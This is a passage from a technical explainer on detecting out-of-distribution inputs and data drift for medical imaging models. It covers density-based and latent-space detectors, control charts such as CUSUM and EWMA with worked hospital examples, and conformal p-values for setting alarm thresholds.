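Every batch came from a single source, but a hospital that wants to stop one knee X-ray among many chest X-rays can't average over a batch of knee X-rays.

The assumption also fails for some data. With a Glow model trained on CelebA, the log-likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at nearly the same value, so no log-likelihood threshold could separate the two sets. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. The results also depend on the type of model. With models trained on images of clothing, the test flagged 99% of pairs of images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces, when the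 model was a variational autoencoder, but 1% when it was PixelCNN.

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that typicality depends on the statistic the designer chooses. The origin is a very unusual sample from the 3,072-dimensional distribution if the statistic is distance from the centre, but an ordinary one if the statistic is the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for almost every sample. Choosing log-likelihood as the statistic answers this objection only if density is meaningful.

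### The choice of coordinates

Density depends on the units and scale that describe the input. If z = f(x) is a reversible change of scale, the density of z is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|,

where f′ is the derivative of f. Where f spreads points apart, the same probability covers a longer interval and the density falls. With more than one variable, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives takes the place of f′.

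Suppose the brightness x of a point lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so brighter points are more common. One engineer stores this brightness as x², and another stores it as x³.

| Stored value | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | More foreign by density |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | x = 0.1 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | neither |
| x³ | 6.67 | 0.74 | x = 0.9 |

All three files contain the same information, but a density gate would treat the two points differently in each. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, rewriting the inputs reversibly should not change a detector's result. They prove that density fails this requirement, since a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any ranking. The typicality test fails too, because with x² every point has the same density and therefore looks perfectly typical.

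A second theorem covers data that follow a known distribution, such as the standard normal. For any two points in two or more dimensions, some reversible change of coordinates swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing the distribution perfectly is therefore not enough to identify an out-of-distribution point.

These proofs use coordinates chosen to make the density test fail, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design input formats that way. But ordinary formats also involve arbitrary choices, such as how a camera converts light into pixel values. An X-ray system could store the intensity of the radiation or its logarithm, and a density model would have to fit a different distribution in each case. The argument shows that a better density estimate alone would not solve the problem, though it doesn't explain why house numbers get high density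 when images are stored as ordinary pixel values.

### The missing comparison

Li and colleagues locate the error in the question that density answers. A gate should flag an input if it is more likely to have come from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, the relevant quantity is

p(x|OOD) / p(x),

the density of x among foreign inputs divided by its density among valid ones. Density gives only the bottom half. Changing coordinates divides both halves by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

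In one example, valid inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The ratio of the foreign density to the valid density is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best score is x itself, with an AUROC of 0.921. A gate that uses the true density of the valid data flags values far from 0 on either side, including values such as −2 that are almost certainly valid, and the AUROC falls to 0.855.

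A worse model of the valid data can make a better gate. Wrongly centring the model at −1 raises the AUROC to 0.919, and centring it at −3 raises it to 0.921. Li and colleagues show that the ideal centre for detection is infinitely far to the left. Shifting the centre left helps only because the foreign inputs are on the right. If they followed N(−2,1) instead, the model centred at −3 would have an AUROC of 0.08.

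Real models show the same conflict. Li and colleagues trained flows of different sizes on CelebA faces and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 photographs as out-of-distribution. The flows that fit the faces worst detected poorly. A better fit improved detection up to a point, then made it worse. The Mahalanobis detector is another example, since it improves with a cruder covariance matrix.

A good density model captures some detail that is irrelevant to the gate. Li and colleagues imagine a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. An accurate model of breeds would then score every dog as a hundred times more unusual than any cat, but this difference doesn't help detect an out-of-distribution input such as an airplane.

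Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop's rule is a ratio if we assume that foreign inputs spread evenly over the whole space. For images, an even spread over all pixel values means random noise, which density detects very well, with an AUROC of 1.000 in Serrà and colleagues' experiments. The complexity correction is also a ratio, with the compressor standing in for the distribution of foreign images.

Another option is to train a second model for the comparison. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports that a Fashion-MNIST image's log-likelihood depends heavily on how much of it is empty background. The method trains one model on the valid images and another on copies with randomly altered pixels. The alterations are meant to destroy the objects but preserve the general statistics of the background. Dividing the first model's density by the second's should then cancel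 the background's influence. The AUROC rose from 0.091 to 0.996 with handwritten digits as the foreign images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add that the entropy of the incoming data appears in the average log-likelihood under both models, so it cancels too.

*Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) replicated the experiments and got slightly lower figures, possibly because it used a simpler model. It followed the original recommendation to alter 10% of the pixels in grey images and 30% in natural ones. These rates are part of the guess about what foreign inputs look like. For the CIFAR-10 experiment, the 2019 researchers chose such settings using grey versions of the CIFAR-10 images as stand-ins for foreign data. If a knee film differs from a chest film in ways that random alterations don't imitate, the ratio may not detect it.

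### Goodness-of-fit tests in latent space

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, examine the latent vector instead of the density. If a flow works perfectly, the latent vector of a random valid image is a sample from the standard normal distribution. Its 3,072 numbers should therefore look like independent draws from a one-dimensional normal distribution, and that many draws are enough to run a statistical test on a single image. Their detector, SITN, has three steps.

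1. It compares the sorted numbers with what a normal distribution would produce, using a measure called the Anderson–Darling statistic.
2. It breaks the latent vector down into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their strengths by the mean. Pure noise gives about 1, and repeating patterns give more.
3. It ranks both results against those of held-out valid images, which also fix the false-alarm rate, and takes the more extreme rank as the score.

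The table gives the AUROC of SITN and the earlier methods, all applied to single images. The models are continuous flows, a newer type than Glow.

| Valid | Foreign | Log-likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
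| house numbers | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | house numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The log-likelihood column still shows the old failure, eight years and several generations of models later. The complexity correction made results worse for models trained on faces, a case Serrà and colleagues had not tried. SITN does best in five of the six rows and nearly ties for best in the other. Its weakest result, 0.671, is for faces against a CIFAR-10 model, where all the methods perform poorly.

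On CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage such as blur, snow or JPEG compression, SITN averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for log-likelihood and 0.69 for typicality. This is an advantage only if the operator wants to flag covariate shifts. SITN was least sensitive to contrast changes, scoring 0.60. It also raised false alarms on valid photographs with large areas of plain background, because the flow did not turn those areas into normal-looking noise. Chest films often have plain dark borders, so a hospital would need to check for this problem.

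The method relies on foreign images leaving visible traces in the latent vector. A perfect flow guarantees that valid images as a group have normally distributed latent vectors, but it guarantees nothing about a single foreign image. Le Lan and Dinh's second theorem shows that someone could add a step to a perfect flow that swaps the latent vectors of one valid and one foreign image without changing the overall distribution. The new flow would also be perfect, and the foreign image would pass. SITN's results therefore depend on which flows training happens to produce, and the evidence so far comes from three sets of small images.

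### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images in small steps. Their error, the diffusion loss, gives an approximate bound on the log-likelihood, so a gate can use it as a score. Li and colleagues tried this with the Diffusion Transformer, a model trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. The score flagged iNaturalist's images of plants and animals as out-of-distribution reasonably well but failed badly on images of textures. When they added noise to the textures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never been trained on them. The ability to remove noise apparently carries over to images with simple local patterns, whatever they show.

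Newer detectors combine the likelihood with other measurements. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) applies a diffusion model to the three-dimensional structures of molecules. To avoid the bias towards simple inputs, it adds 18 features of the path an input follows between data and noise. The method assumes that molecules unlike the training data follow unusual paths even when their likelihood looks normal.

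DiffPath, a detector that Heng, Thiery and Soh published in 2024, uses only the path, measuring how quickly it changes and how sharply it bends. Bomatter and colleagues cite a warning from the DiffPath paper's own tests with CIFAR-10 and CelebA, whose images differ in resolution. Enlarging the smaller images to match the larger ones gave an AUROC of 0.999, but shrinking the larger images instead gave 0.502, no better than chance. Enlarging an image blurs it, so the first test mostly measured blur. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing its gate on knee films that had been resized and chest films that had not.

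## Control charts for a stream of inputs

A gate that scores inputs one at a time can stop a misfiled knee X-ray, but it can't show that misfiled X-rays have become more common. If a hospital used to receive one every two days and now receives four a day, something has probably gone wrong before the images reach the gate, perhaps in the software that routes them.

Statistical process control is a set of methods for detecting such changes. Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on the quality of telephone equipment, drew the first control chart in 1924. A control chart plots a number over time, such as the day's average score, and raises an alarm when the number leaves its normal range.

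### Common and special causes

Shewhart's method depends on separating two sources of variation. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter of a process that works as intended, while special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, illustrate the difference with a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's blood pressure. If its maker specifies that 95% of predictions will be within 5 mmHg of the true value, errors that match this specification are common-cause variation. A new hospital guideline on treating low blood pressure could change how a patient's medication relates to later readings, and the extra errors that resulted would be special-cause variation.

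A special cause may affect a single observation, such as one misfiled film, or it may continue until someone corrects it.

An operator uses a control chart in two phases. In the baseline phase, the operator collects data while the process is known to be sound, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the plotted number, and sets control limits from them. In the monitoring phase, the operator compares each new point with those limits. If the chart plots daily averages, the limits must be based on the standard deviation of those averages, called the standard error. For an average of n independent scores, the standard error is the standard deviation of a single score divided by √n, so averaging 100 scores reduces it to a tenth of the single-score value.

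### The three-sigma chart

Shewhart's chart gives an alarm when a point falls outside μ ± 3σ. If the points are independent and normally distributed, each point from an in-control process falls outside these limits with probability p = 0.0027.

The average run length, L, is the mean number of plotted points up to and including the first alarm. The chart always uses one point. With probability 1 − p that point gives no alarm, and the expected wait from there is L again. Therefore

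L = 1 + (1 − p)L, which gives L = 1/p = 1/0.0027 ≈ 370.

This is only an average, and there is a 24% chance of a false alarm within the first 100 points.

If the operator plots one point a day, an average of 370 points between false alarms means about one false alarm a year. But if a system receives 10,000 valid inputs a day and plots each one, it gives an average of 10,000 × 0.0027 = 27 false alarms a day.

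### CUSUM and EWMA

The three-sigma chart judges each point without regard to earlier ones, so it can miss a long run of slightly high values. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the deviations instead. It first converts each point x to z = (x − μ)/σ, then keeps one sum for upward shifts and another for downward shifts:

S⁺ₜ = max(0, S⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

S⁻ₜ = max(0, S⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

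Both sums start at 0, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds h. The allowance k makes the sums shrink back towards 0 when the process is sound. Operators usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the sums from going negative during a long quiet period and delaying a later alarm.

The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, keeps a running average that gives recent points more weight:

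Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁, with an alarm when Eₜ is outside ±c√(λ/(2 − λ)).

With λ = 0.2, today's point gets 20% of the weight, yesterday's gets 16%, and the one before that gets 12.8%. If c = 3, the limits are ±1.

The table follows four invented days after an upward shift.

| Day | z | Three-sigma (limit 3) | CUSUM, k = 0.5 (limit 4) | EWMA, λ = 0.2 (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | no alarm | 0.7 | 0.24 |
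| 2 | 2.6 | no alarm | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.9 | no alarm | 3.2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.1 | no alarm | 4.8, alarm | 1.02, alarm |

Hotelling's T² chart monitors several variables at once. It plots the squared Mahalanobis distance between their averages and the baseline means, multiplied by the number of inputs averaged, so it also detects changes in how the variables combine.

### A drift worked by hand

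Suppose a hospital receives 100 films a day and charts the daily average of their scores. Scores have a mean of 0 for valid films and 5 for OOD films, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The share of OOD films then rises from 0.5% to 4%.

1. Before the drift, the expected daily average is 0.005 × 5 = 0.025.
2. Afterwards it is 0.04 × 5 = 0.200, a rise of 0.175.
3. The standard error for 100 films is about 1/√100 = 0.1, so the average has moved by 1.75 standard errors.
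4. The upper three-sigma limit is 3 standard errors above the old average, which is 1.25 above the new one. A normal variable exceeds that limit with probability 0.106, so the mean wait for an alarm is 1/0.106, or 9.5 days.

The CUSUM grows by about 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25 a day, so it takes about four days to pass h = 4. The table also includes a common addition to the three-sigma chart, an alarm whenever two of the last three points lie on the same side of the mean and more than two standard errors from it.

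| Chart | Mean days between false alarms | Mean days to detect the drift | OOD films received by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma | 370 | 9.5 | 38 |
| Three-sigma with the two-of-three rule | 225 | 5.0 | 20 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | 3.9 | 16 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4.77 | 370 | 4.5 | 18 |

At h = 4, the CUSUM is faster than the three-sigma chart partly because its threshold allows more false alarms. In the last row, it no longer allows more false alarms than the three-sigma chart, and it still detects the drift in less than half the time.

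If the chart is the only safeguard, the system acts on all the films in the last column. A gate that applied a three-sigma limit to each film would stop about 98% of these OOD films on arrival. The chart would then be used to show that the number of such films had risen, so that someone could look for the cause.

The calculation assumes the number of OOD films is the same every day. If the number varies at random, some days have seven or eight, and the three-sigma chart detects the drift in about 5.4 days. The chart also gives a false alarm about every 200 days instead of every 370. The CUSUM's detection time hardly changes because it depends mainly on the average rise.

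### Simulated streams of medical images

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) applied control charts to both single images and daily averages in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. Most of the team work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The paper is the journal version of the preprint with the knee X-ray example.

They needed a score to plot. Average brightness, contrast and texture did not separate chest X-rays from other medical images well enough, so they compared features from an autoencoder, an ordinary classifier and a network trained by contrastive learning. Contrastive learning gives images with the same label similar features and images with different labels dissimilar ones. They scored each image by either its Mahalanobis distance from the average feature vector of the valid images or its cosine similarity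 to that vector. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and falls as an image becomes less like the valid ones.

For CT scans, the valid images were axial slices, which cut across the body, and the foreign ones were slices in the other two directions. The networks trained on labelled examples of both, which made the task easier than detecting an unforeseen kind of image. For chest X-rays, the classifier learned only to separate healthy films from abnormal ones. The table shows results with three-sigma limits on single images. The first two rows are for the combination of network and score that Zamzmi and colleagues judged best.

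| Valid images | Foreign images | Foreign images flagged | Valid images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axial CT slices | CT slices in other directions | 98.0% | 15.2% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other kinds of medical image | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% |
| Chest X-rays from one collection (NIH) | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital (PadChest) | 85.2% | 17.4% |

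Features mattered greatly for the CT task. With the autoencoder and cosine similarity, the chart flagged only 1.4% of the foreign slices.

If scores are normally distributed, a three-sigma limit should flag 0.27% of valid images. The CT detector flagged 15% of valid slices, about 56 times as many. One possible reason is that the mean and standard deviation came from the training images. A network's features often cluster more tightly for training images than for new ones, which would make the limits too narrow. Skewed scores would have a similar effect.

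The false-alarm rate for chest X-rays rose from 0.9% to 14.9% and 17.4% with different sets of foreign images. A three-sigma limit depends only on valid images, so changing the foreign set should not change the share of valid images flagged. The experiments must have differed in some other way, such as the network or the valid images used for testing.

Some of the published figures conflict. For the CT detector, the journal's table gives a specificity (the share of valid images passed) of 0.884, but its text and the table in the preprint by Zamzmi and colleagues both give 0.848, which agrees with the reported accuracy of 0.913. The 0.884 is probably a slip, since it is also the upper end of the confidence interval. For chest X-rays against other images, the preprint gives an accuracy of 0.995 in its abstract and 0.95 in its table. Overall accuracy must lie between the share of foreign images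 flagged and the share of valid images passed, which the journal reports as 0.984 and 0.991, so neither preprint figure fits. The journal version omits that accuracy figure and lowers the preprint's results for children's X-rays from 0.894 and 0.891 to 0.854 and 0.851.

To test monitoring, Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. During the first 30 days, 0–1% of each day's images were out-of-distribution. After that, the share rose to 3–5% for CT slices and 2–4% for chest X-rays. They charted the daily average cosine similarity.

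On the CT stream, the CUSUM gave an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart gave one on day 34 in the journal version and on day 37 in the preprint. On the chest X-ray stream, the daily averages moved towards the lower three-sigma limit but did not cross it. The CUSUM detected that change without delay according to the journal version, after one day according to the preprint's text, and after two days according to its table. Such small differences mean little in a short simulation with random daily inputs.

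The three-sigma chart may also respond slowly because its limits are too wide. According to its description, the limits for daily averages are based on the standard deviation of the valid images. If that means the standard deviation of single images, the limits are about ten times too wide for an average of 100 independent images.

The preprint also reports no false alarms on either stream for any of four values of k, but the 30 days before the change are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A chart with an average run length of 168 days would have more than an 80% chance of raising no alarm in 30 days.

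### CUSUM on mammograms

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, a 2024 paper also led by FDA researchers, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues measured false alarms more directly by repeating a simulation 1,000 times. They ran a cancer-detection model on 100 cancer-free mammogram exams a day and charted its specificity, the share of those exams it correctly called negative. After 60 days, they applied a filter that removed noise from the images, and specificity rose from 0.837 to 0.876, a rise of about 1.56 standard deviations of the daily figure.

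| k | h | Mean detection delay | Mean time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 days | none occurred |

Raising either k or h reduces false alarms but makes detection slower. The theoretical delay for the first row is 4.33 days, about a day longer than the observed delay. At least part of that gap may come from how the days are counted, since the theoretical figure includes the day of the alarm.

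The times between false alarms are extrapolations. Each simulation had only 60 days before the change, and at the settings in the first row, roughly four in five simulations had no false alarm in that period. Prathapan and colleagues divided the total number of days observed by the number of false alarms, a standard method for such data. The method assumes that the alarm rate would stay the same on later days, which is optimistic for a CUSUM because it starts at 0 and needs several days to build up.

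Smaller changes take much longer to detect. In another simulation, where a performance measure fell by 0.6 standard deviations, the mean delay was 26.5 days with k = 0.6 and h = 4, and 184 days with k = 1. The larger k exceeded the shift, so the sum tended to shrink even after the change.

In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) chart the test negativity rate, the share of exams that the model calls negative. This rate can be calculated without waiting to learn which patients have cancer. When it shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected the change in an average of five days or less, with 293 days between false alarms. With about 40 exams a day, they expected almost no false alarms in 60 days at settings that still detected changes quickly. The rate can also change because more patients have cancer,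 so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate.

An operator can choose a control chart's settings based on how many false alarms staff can handle. *AIM-CU* (Prathapan, 2025) describes an FDA software tool that takes an acceptable false-alarm rate, finds suitable CUSUM settings and estimates the delay in detecting a given shift.

### Skewed scores

Many detector scores have a long upper tail, so three-sigma limits don't give the false-alarm probability of 0.0027 that they give for a normally distributed score. For valid inputs with two normal features, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, which puts the limits at −4 and 8. A squared distance can't be negative, so only the upper limit can trigger an alarm. Valid inputs exceed it with probability e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, which at 10,000 inputs a day means about 183 false alarms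 instead of 27.

Averaging largely fixes this, because averages of many independent scores are close to normally distributed. For the mean of 100 such distances, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.3%. For single inputs, the operator can chart the logarithm of the score if that makes it more symmetrical, or set the limit directly from ranked valid scores.

Prathapan and colleagues (2026) found that CUSUM can tolerate non-normal data when tuned to detect small shifts. A low k lets the sum build up over many points, so the outcome doesn't depend on any single extreme value.

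### Correlated inputs

The formula for the standard error assumes inputs are independent, but slices of one patient's CT scan are not, because they show the same body on the same scanner. Zamzmi and colleagues list this as a limitation because their data did not identify which slices belonged to the same patient.

Correlation between slices from the same patient can make the control limits much too narrow. Suppose a day's 100 slices come from five patients with 20 slices each, and the scores of two slices from the same patient have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the daily average is then 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what the formula for independent slices gives, and the standard error is 2.6 times larger. Limits meant to lie at three standard errors lie at 1.16, so the chart gives a false alarm on about one day in four. Averaging each patient's scores first and treating the patient as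 the unit corrects this, as does computing the standard deviation from the daily averages of the baseline phase.

Inputs from nearby days can also be similar. A clinic may see different patients on Mondays, and pneumonia is more common in winter. Feng and colleagues suggest using known patterns like these to model the expected value for each date, then charting the residuals, the differences between the observed and expected values. If the model captures the pattern, the chart can still flag an unusual winter without raising an alarm over an ordinary one.

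### Too short a baseline

The average run length of 370 also depends on knowing μ and σ exactly. An estimate of σ from a baseline of 20 independent daily averages is typically off by about 16%.

| Estimate of σ | Actual position of the three-sigma limits | Mean days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 16% too low | 2.52σ | 85 |
| exact | 3σ | 370 |
| 16% too high | 3.48σ | about 2,000 |

The last case is no better, because limits that wide also delay true alarms. With 100 baseline days, the typical error falls to about 7%, and the corresponding range is roughly 190 to 760 days.

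A hospital can wait longer before relying on the chart, or start with provisional limits and revise them after checking that the early data were sound. Re-estimating limits from live data risks building drift into them.

Charting more variables separately also produces more false alarms. Ten independent three-sigma charts together give one about every 37 days. A single Hotelling chart avoids this increase, but estimating its covariance matrix takes far more baseline data as variables are added. Feng and colleagues warn that traditional charts can give too many false alarms or miss real changes when the inputs have many dimensions. They recommend selecting variables or compressing the inputs first, but this discards some information and can hide changes in it.

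### Rare inputs in a daily average

Averaging 100 scores reduces random noise, but it also dilutes the effect of a single OOD input. In the worked example, one OOD film scores five standard deviations above the typical valid film but raises the daily average by only half a standard error.

When foreign inputs are rare but score far from valid ones, charting the number of flags works better. With a three-sigma limit on each film, the hospital in the example would expect 0.76 flags a day before the drift and 4.2 afterwards. An alarm at five or more flags a day would detect the drift in about 2.5 days on average and give a false alarm only about once in 1,000 days, which is better than any of the charts of the daily average. But the calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed. If the gate flagged 15% of valid images, as the CT detector did, the four OOD films would be hard to notice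 among about 15 false flags a day.

Charting averages works better for the opposite kind of drift, in which every input changes a little. If a new scanner raises all scores by 0.3 standard deviations, hardly any films cross the limit for a single film, but the average of 100 films moves by three standard errors. A hospital that expects both kinds of drift can run both charts and widen the limits slightly to offset the extra false alarms.

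### Treatments that change the outcome

An operator may want to chart a model's accuracy as well as its inputs. In medicine this can mislead, because doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60 of 100 patients would be sick after surgery without medication. The doctors give medication to all 100, and only 30 are sick. A chart that compares the prediction with the result would make the model appear to overestimate the risk.

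Treatment can also hide a real decline in a model's performance. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, study a hypothetical model that predicts nausea after surgery with and without medication. If the model works well, doctors tend to give each treatment to the patients who will do well on it. The recorded results then look better than they would for patients in general, so a simple chart may signal the decline too late. Feng and colleagues consider several remedies.

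- Weighting counts each patient in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment they received. If one in five patients of a certain kind goes without medication, each of those patients counts as five. The hospital first has to observe its doctors' habits for a while, and the method fails if some kind of patient always receives the same treatment.
- Randomising the treatment makes those probabilities known, but it is acceptable only for mild conditions, and nausea may be one of them.
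- Another chart checks whether the predicted risks are more extreme than the actual rates in any subgroup, given the treatment that patients received. It needs no weights, but a hospital has to check the model's predicted risks beforehand, since an old error in a small subgroup can also cause an alarm.

In a simulation comparing these charts, the risk of nausea rose for 40% of patients. The simple chart performed poorly, and the subgroup check was the most likely to detect the change. The simulation favoured that check because one of its subgroups contained exactly the patients whose risk had changed. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected treated patients, but slowed it when the change affected untreated patients, because randomisation left fewer patients untreated.

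Charting the inputs avoids most of this bias, because the hospital takes the X-ray before the model makes its prediction. Follow-up scans are an exception, since they show the effects of earlier treatment.

### Alarms about harmless change

A chart of inputs can detect that the stream has changed, but not whether the change makes the model less reliable. The detector's alarms on 85% of the Spanish chest X-rays might be justified if the classifier handles those images badly, but otherwise they would waste a radiologist's time. In the mammogram experiment, the CUSUM responded to a rise in specificity. That could be an improvement, but the hospital can't tell from specificity alone whether the filter also made the model miss more cancers.

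An alarm is hard to interpret even in a simulation where the change is known. Zamzmi and colleagues added children's X-rays to a stream of adult ones, and the CUSUM detected them quickly. They caution that a hospital could not attribute such an alarm to age, because a new site or a different imaging technique might produce the same signal. Their chart also gave false alarms before the change. The 14.9% false-alarm rate on single adult images seems a more likely explanation for these than the one they suggest, which is partly that X-rays of older teenagers resemble those of adults. That resemblance would more naturally cause misses.

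Charting a model's accuracy alone is not a substitute for charting its inputs. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detectors on X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and on artificial changes. They found that a model's performance was a poor proxy for drift in its inputs, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images. A hospital that charts both inputs and accuracy can check whether an input alarm coincides with a fall in accuracy, although the labels needed to measure accuracy may arrive late.

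Another way to reduce harmless alarms is to account for differences between patients. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes charts of how often a model reports each finding. From baseline cases, a separate statistical model estimates the probability p of a positive output for each scan, given facts such as the patient's age and sex. The CUSUM then adds up evidence that the odds of a positive output have changed by a factor R, such as 2. In the standard form of this chart, each scan contributes

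ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) if the output is positive, and ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) if it is negative.

With R = 2, a positive output adds 0.60 for a patient with p = 0.1 but only 0.22 for one with p = 0.6. The chart should therefore not signal when more elderly patients arrive and the model reports more pneumonia, as long as the increase matches what is expected for their age. Adjusting for age can also suppress a useful alarm. If the hospital begins to receive children, the chart may fail to signal even though nobody has validated the model on children.

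## Setting and validating the threshold

After setting a threshold, a hospital might claim that its gate flags at most 1% of valid films and that it passes at most 1% of foreign ones. Valid films can support only the first claim, about false alarms, because they carry no information about what the foreign films will look like.

A gate that ignores the image and flags 1% of films at random has a 1% false-alarm rate but misses 99% of the knees. Bomatter and colleagues note a milder version of this problem in their latent-space test. A poorer model of the valid images should cause more misses, but it doesn't change the false-alarm rate, because they set the threshold using held-out valid images. They add that balancing the two errors would require foreign data. The examples below aim for a 1% false-alarm rate, though the right target depends on how serious each kind of error is.

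### Conformal p-values

A three-sigma limit gives a known false-alarm rate only if the scores follow a normal distribution. A method based on ranks avoids that assumption. It needs a calibration set, which consists of valid inputs that nobody used in training and that serve only to set the threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the following quantity:

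p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1),

where n is the size of the calibration set. A small p means that few valid inputs look as foreign as the new one, and the gate flags an input when p is at or below the chosen limit.

With 999 calibration films and a 1% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score. The gate flags any film that scores above it, so at most nine calibration films score as high as a flagged film. The proof that this gives a false-alarm rate of 1% takes four steps.

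1. Add one new valid film to the 999 calibration films and rank all 1,000 scores.
2. If the films are independent draws from the same distribution, nothing sets the new one apart, so every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. Statisticians call this exchangeability.
3. The new film therefore has a probability of 1/1,000 of taking any particular place in the ranking.
4. The gate flags it only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%.

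Ties can only lower this figure, because the formula counts a tied calibration film as a reason not to flag.

The proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove a similar guarantee for sets of predicted values in a textbook draft, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. That guarantee holds with any scoring function, but they call the choice of function the most important decision in practice, because a poor one can make the result uninformative.

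The proof depends on step 2, which can fail in several ways. If the network trained on the calibration films, it probably fits them better than new films, so new valid films score too high and false alarms exceed 1%. Drift after calibration has a similar effect. Inputs can also depend on one another. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) set such a threshold for a robot that has to avoid situations its model can't predict, such as new ways for a Jenga tower to fall. Each step of a run depends on earlier steps, so they summarise each run by a high quantile of its scores and calibrate on whole runs. A hospital could do the same for CT slices by treating each patient as a run.

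The calibration set also has a minimum size. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), which is about 2% with 50 films, so a gate with a 1% limit would never flag anything. A 1% limit needs at least 99 films.

### The false-alarm rate for one calibration set

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that a hospital might have collected. A hospital has only one set, and the tenth-highest score in that set may be unusually high or low.

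If the scores have a continuous distribution, the share of all valid films that score higher than a given calibration film is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The gate's true false-alarm rate is the tenth smallest of these 999 shares, which follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a true rate above 1%, and about 7% give one above 1.5%.

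| Calibration films | Flag if at most this many score as high | True false-alarm rate in the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 999 | 9 | 0.54% to 1.56% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 0.84% to 1.17% |

Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(n × limit). A stricter limit therefore needs more data for the same relative precision, and a limit of 0.1% would need about 10,000 films to match the relative spread in the middle row.

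They also construct p-values with a stronger guarantee, called calibration-conditional. The user chooses a probability, such as 90%, and with at least that probability, the calibration set will be one that keeps the true false-alarm rate within whatever limit the user picks. The method replaces each p-value with a larger one. With 1,000 calibration points, for example, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046.

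Larger p-values mean fewer flags and more misses. The next table applies three guarantees to 999 calibration films with a 1% limit. The last column assumes that valid and foreign scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1.

| Guarantee | Flag if at most this many score as high | Approximate miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on average over calibration sets | 9 | 25% |
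| At most 1% for 90% of calibration sets, at this limit only | 5 | 31% |
| The same, at every limit simultaneously | 3 | 36% |

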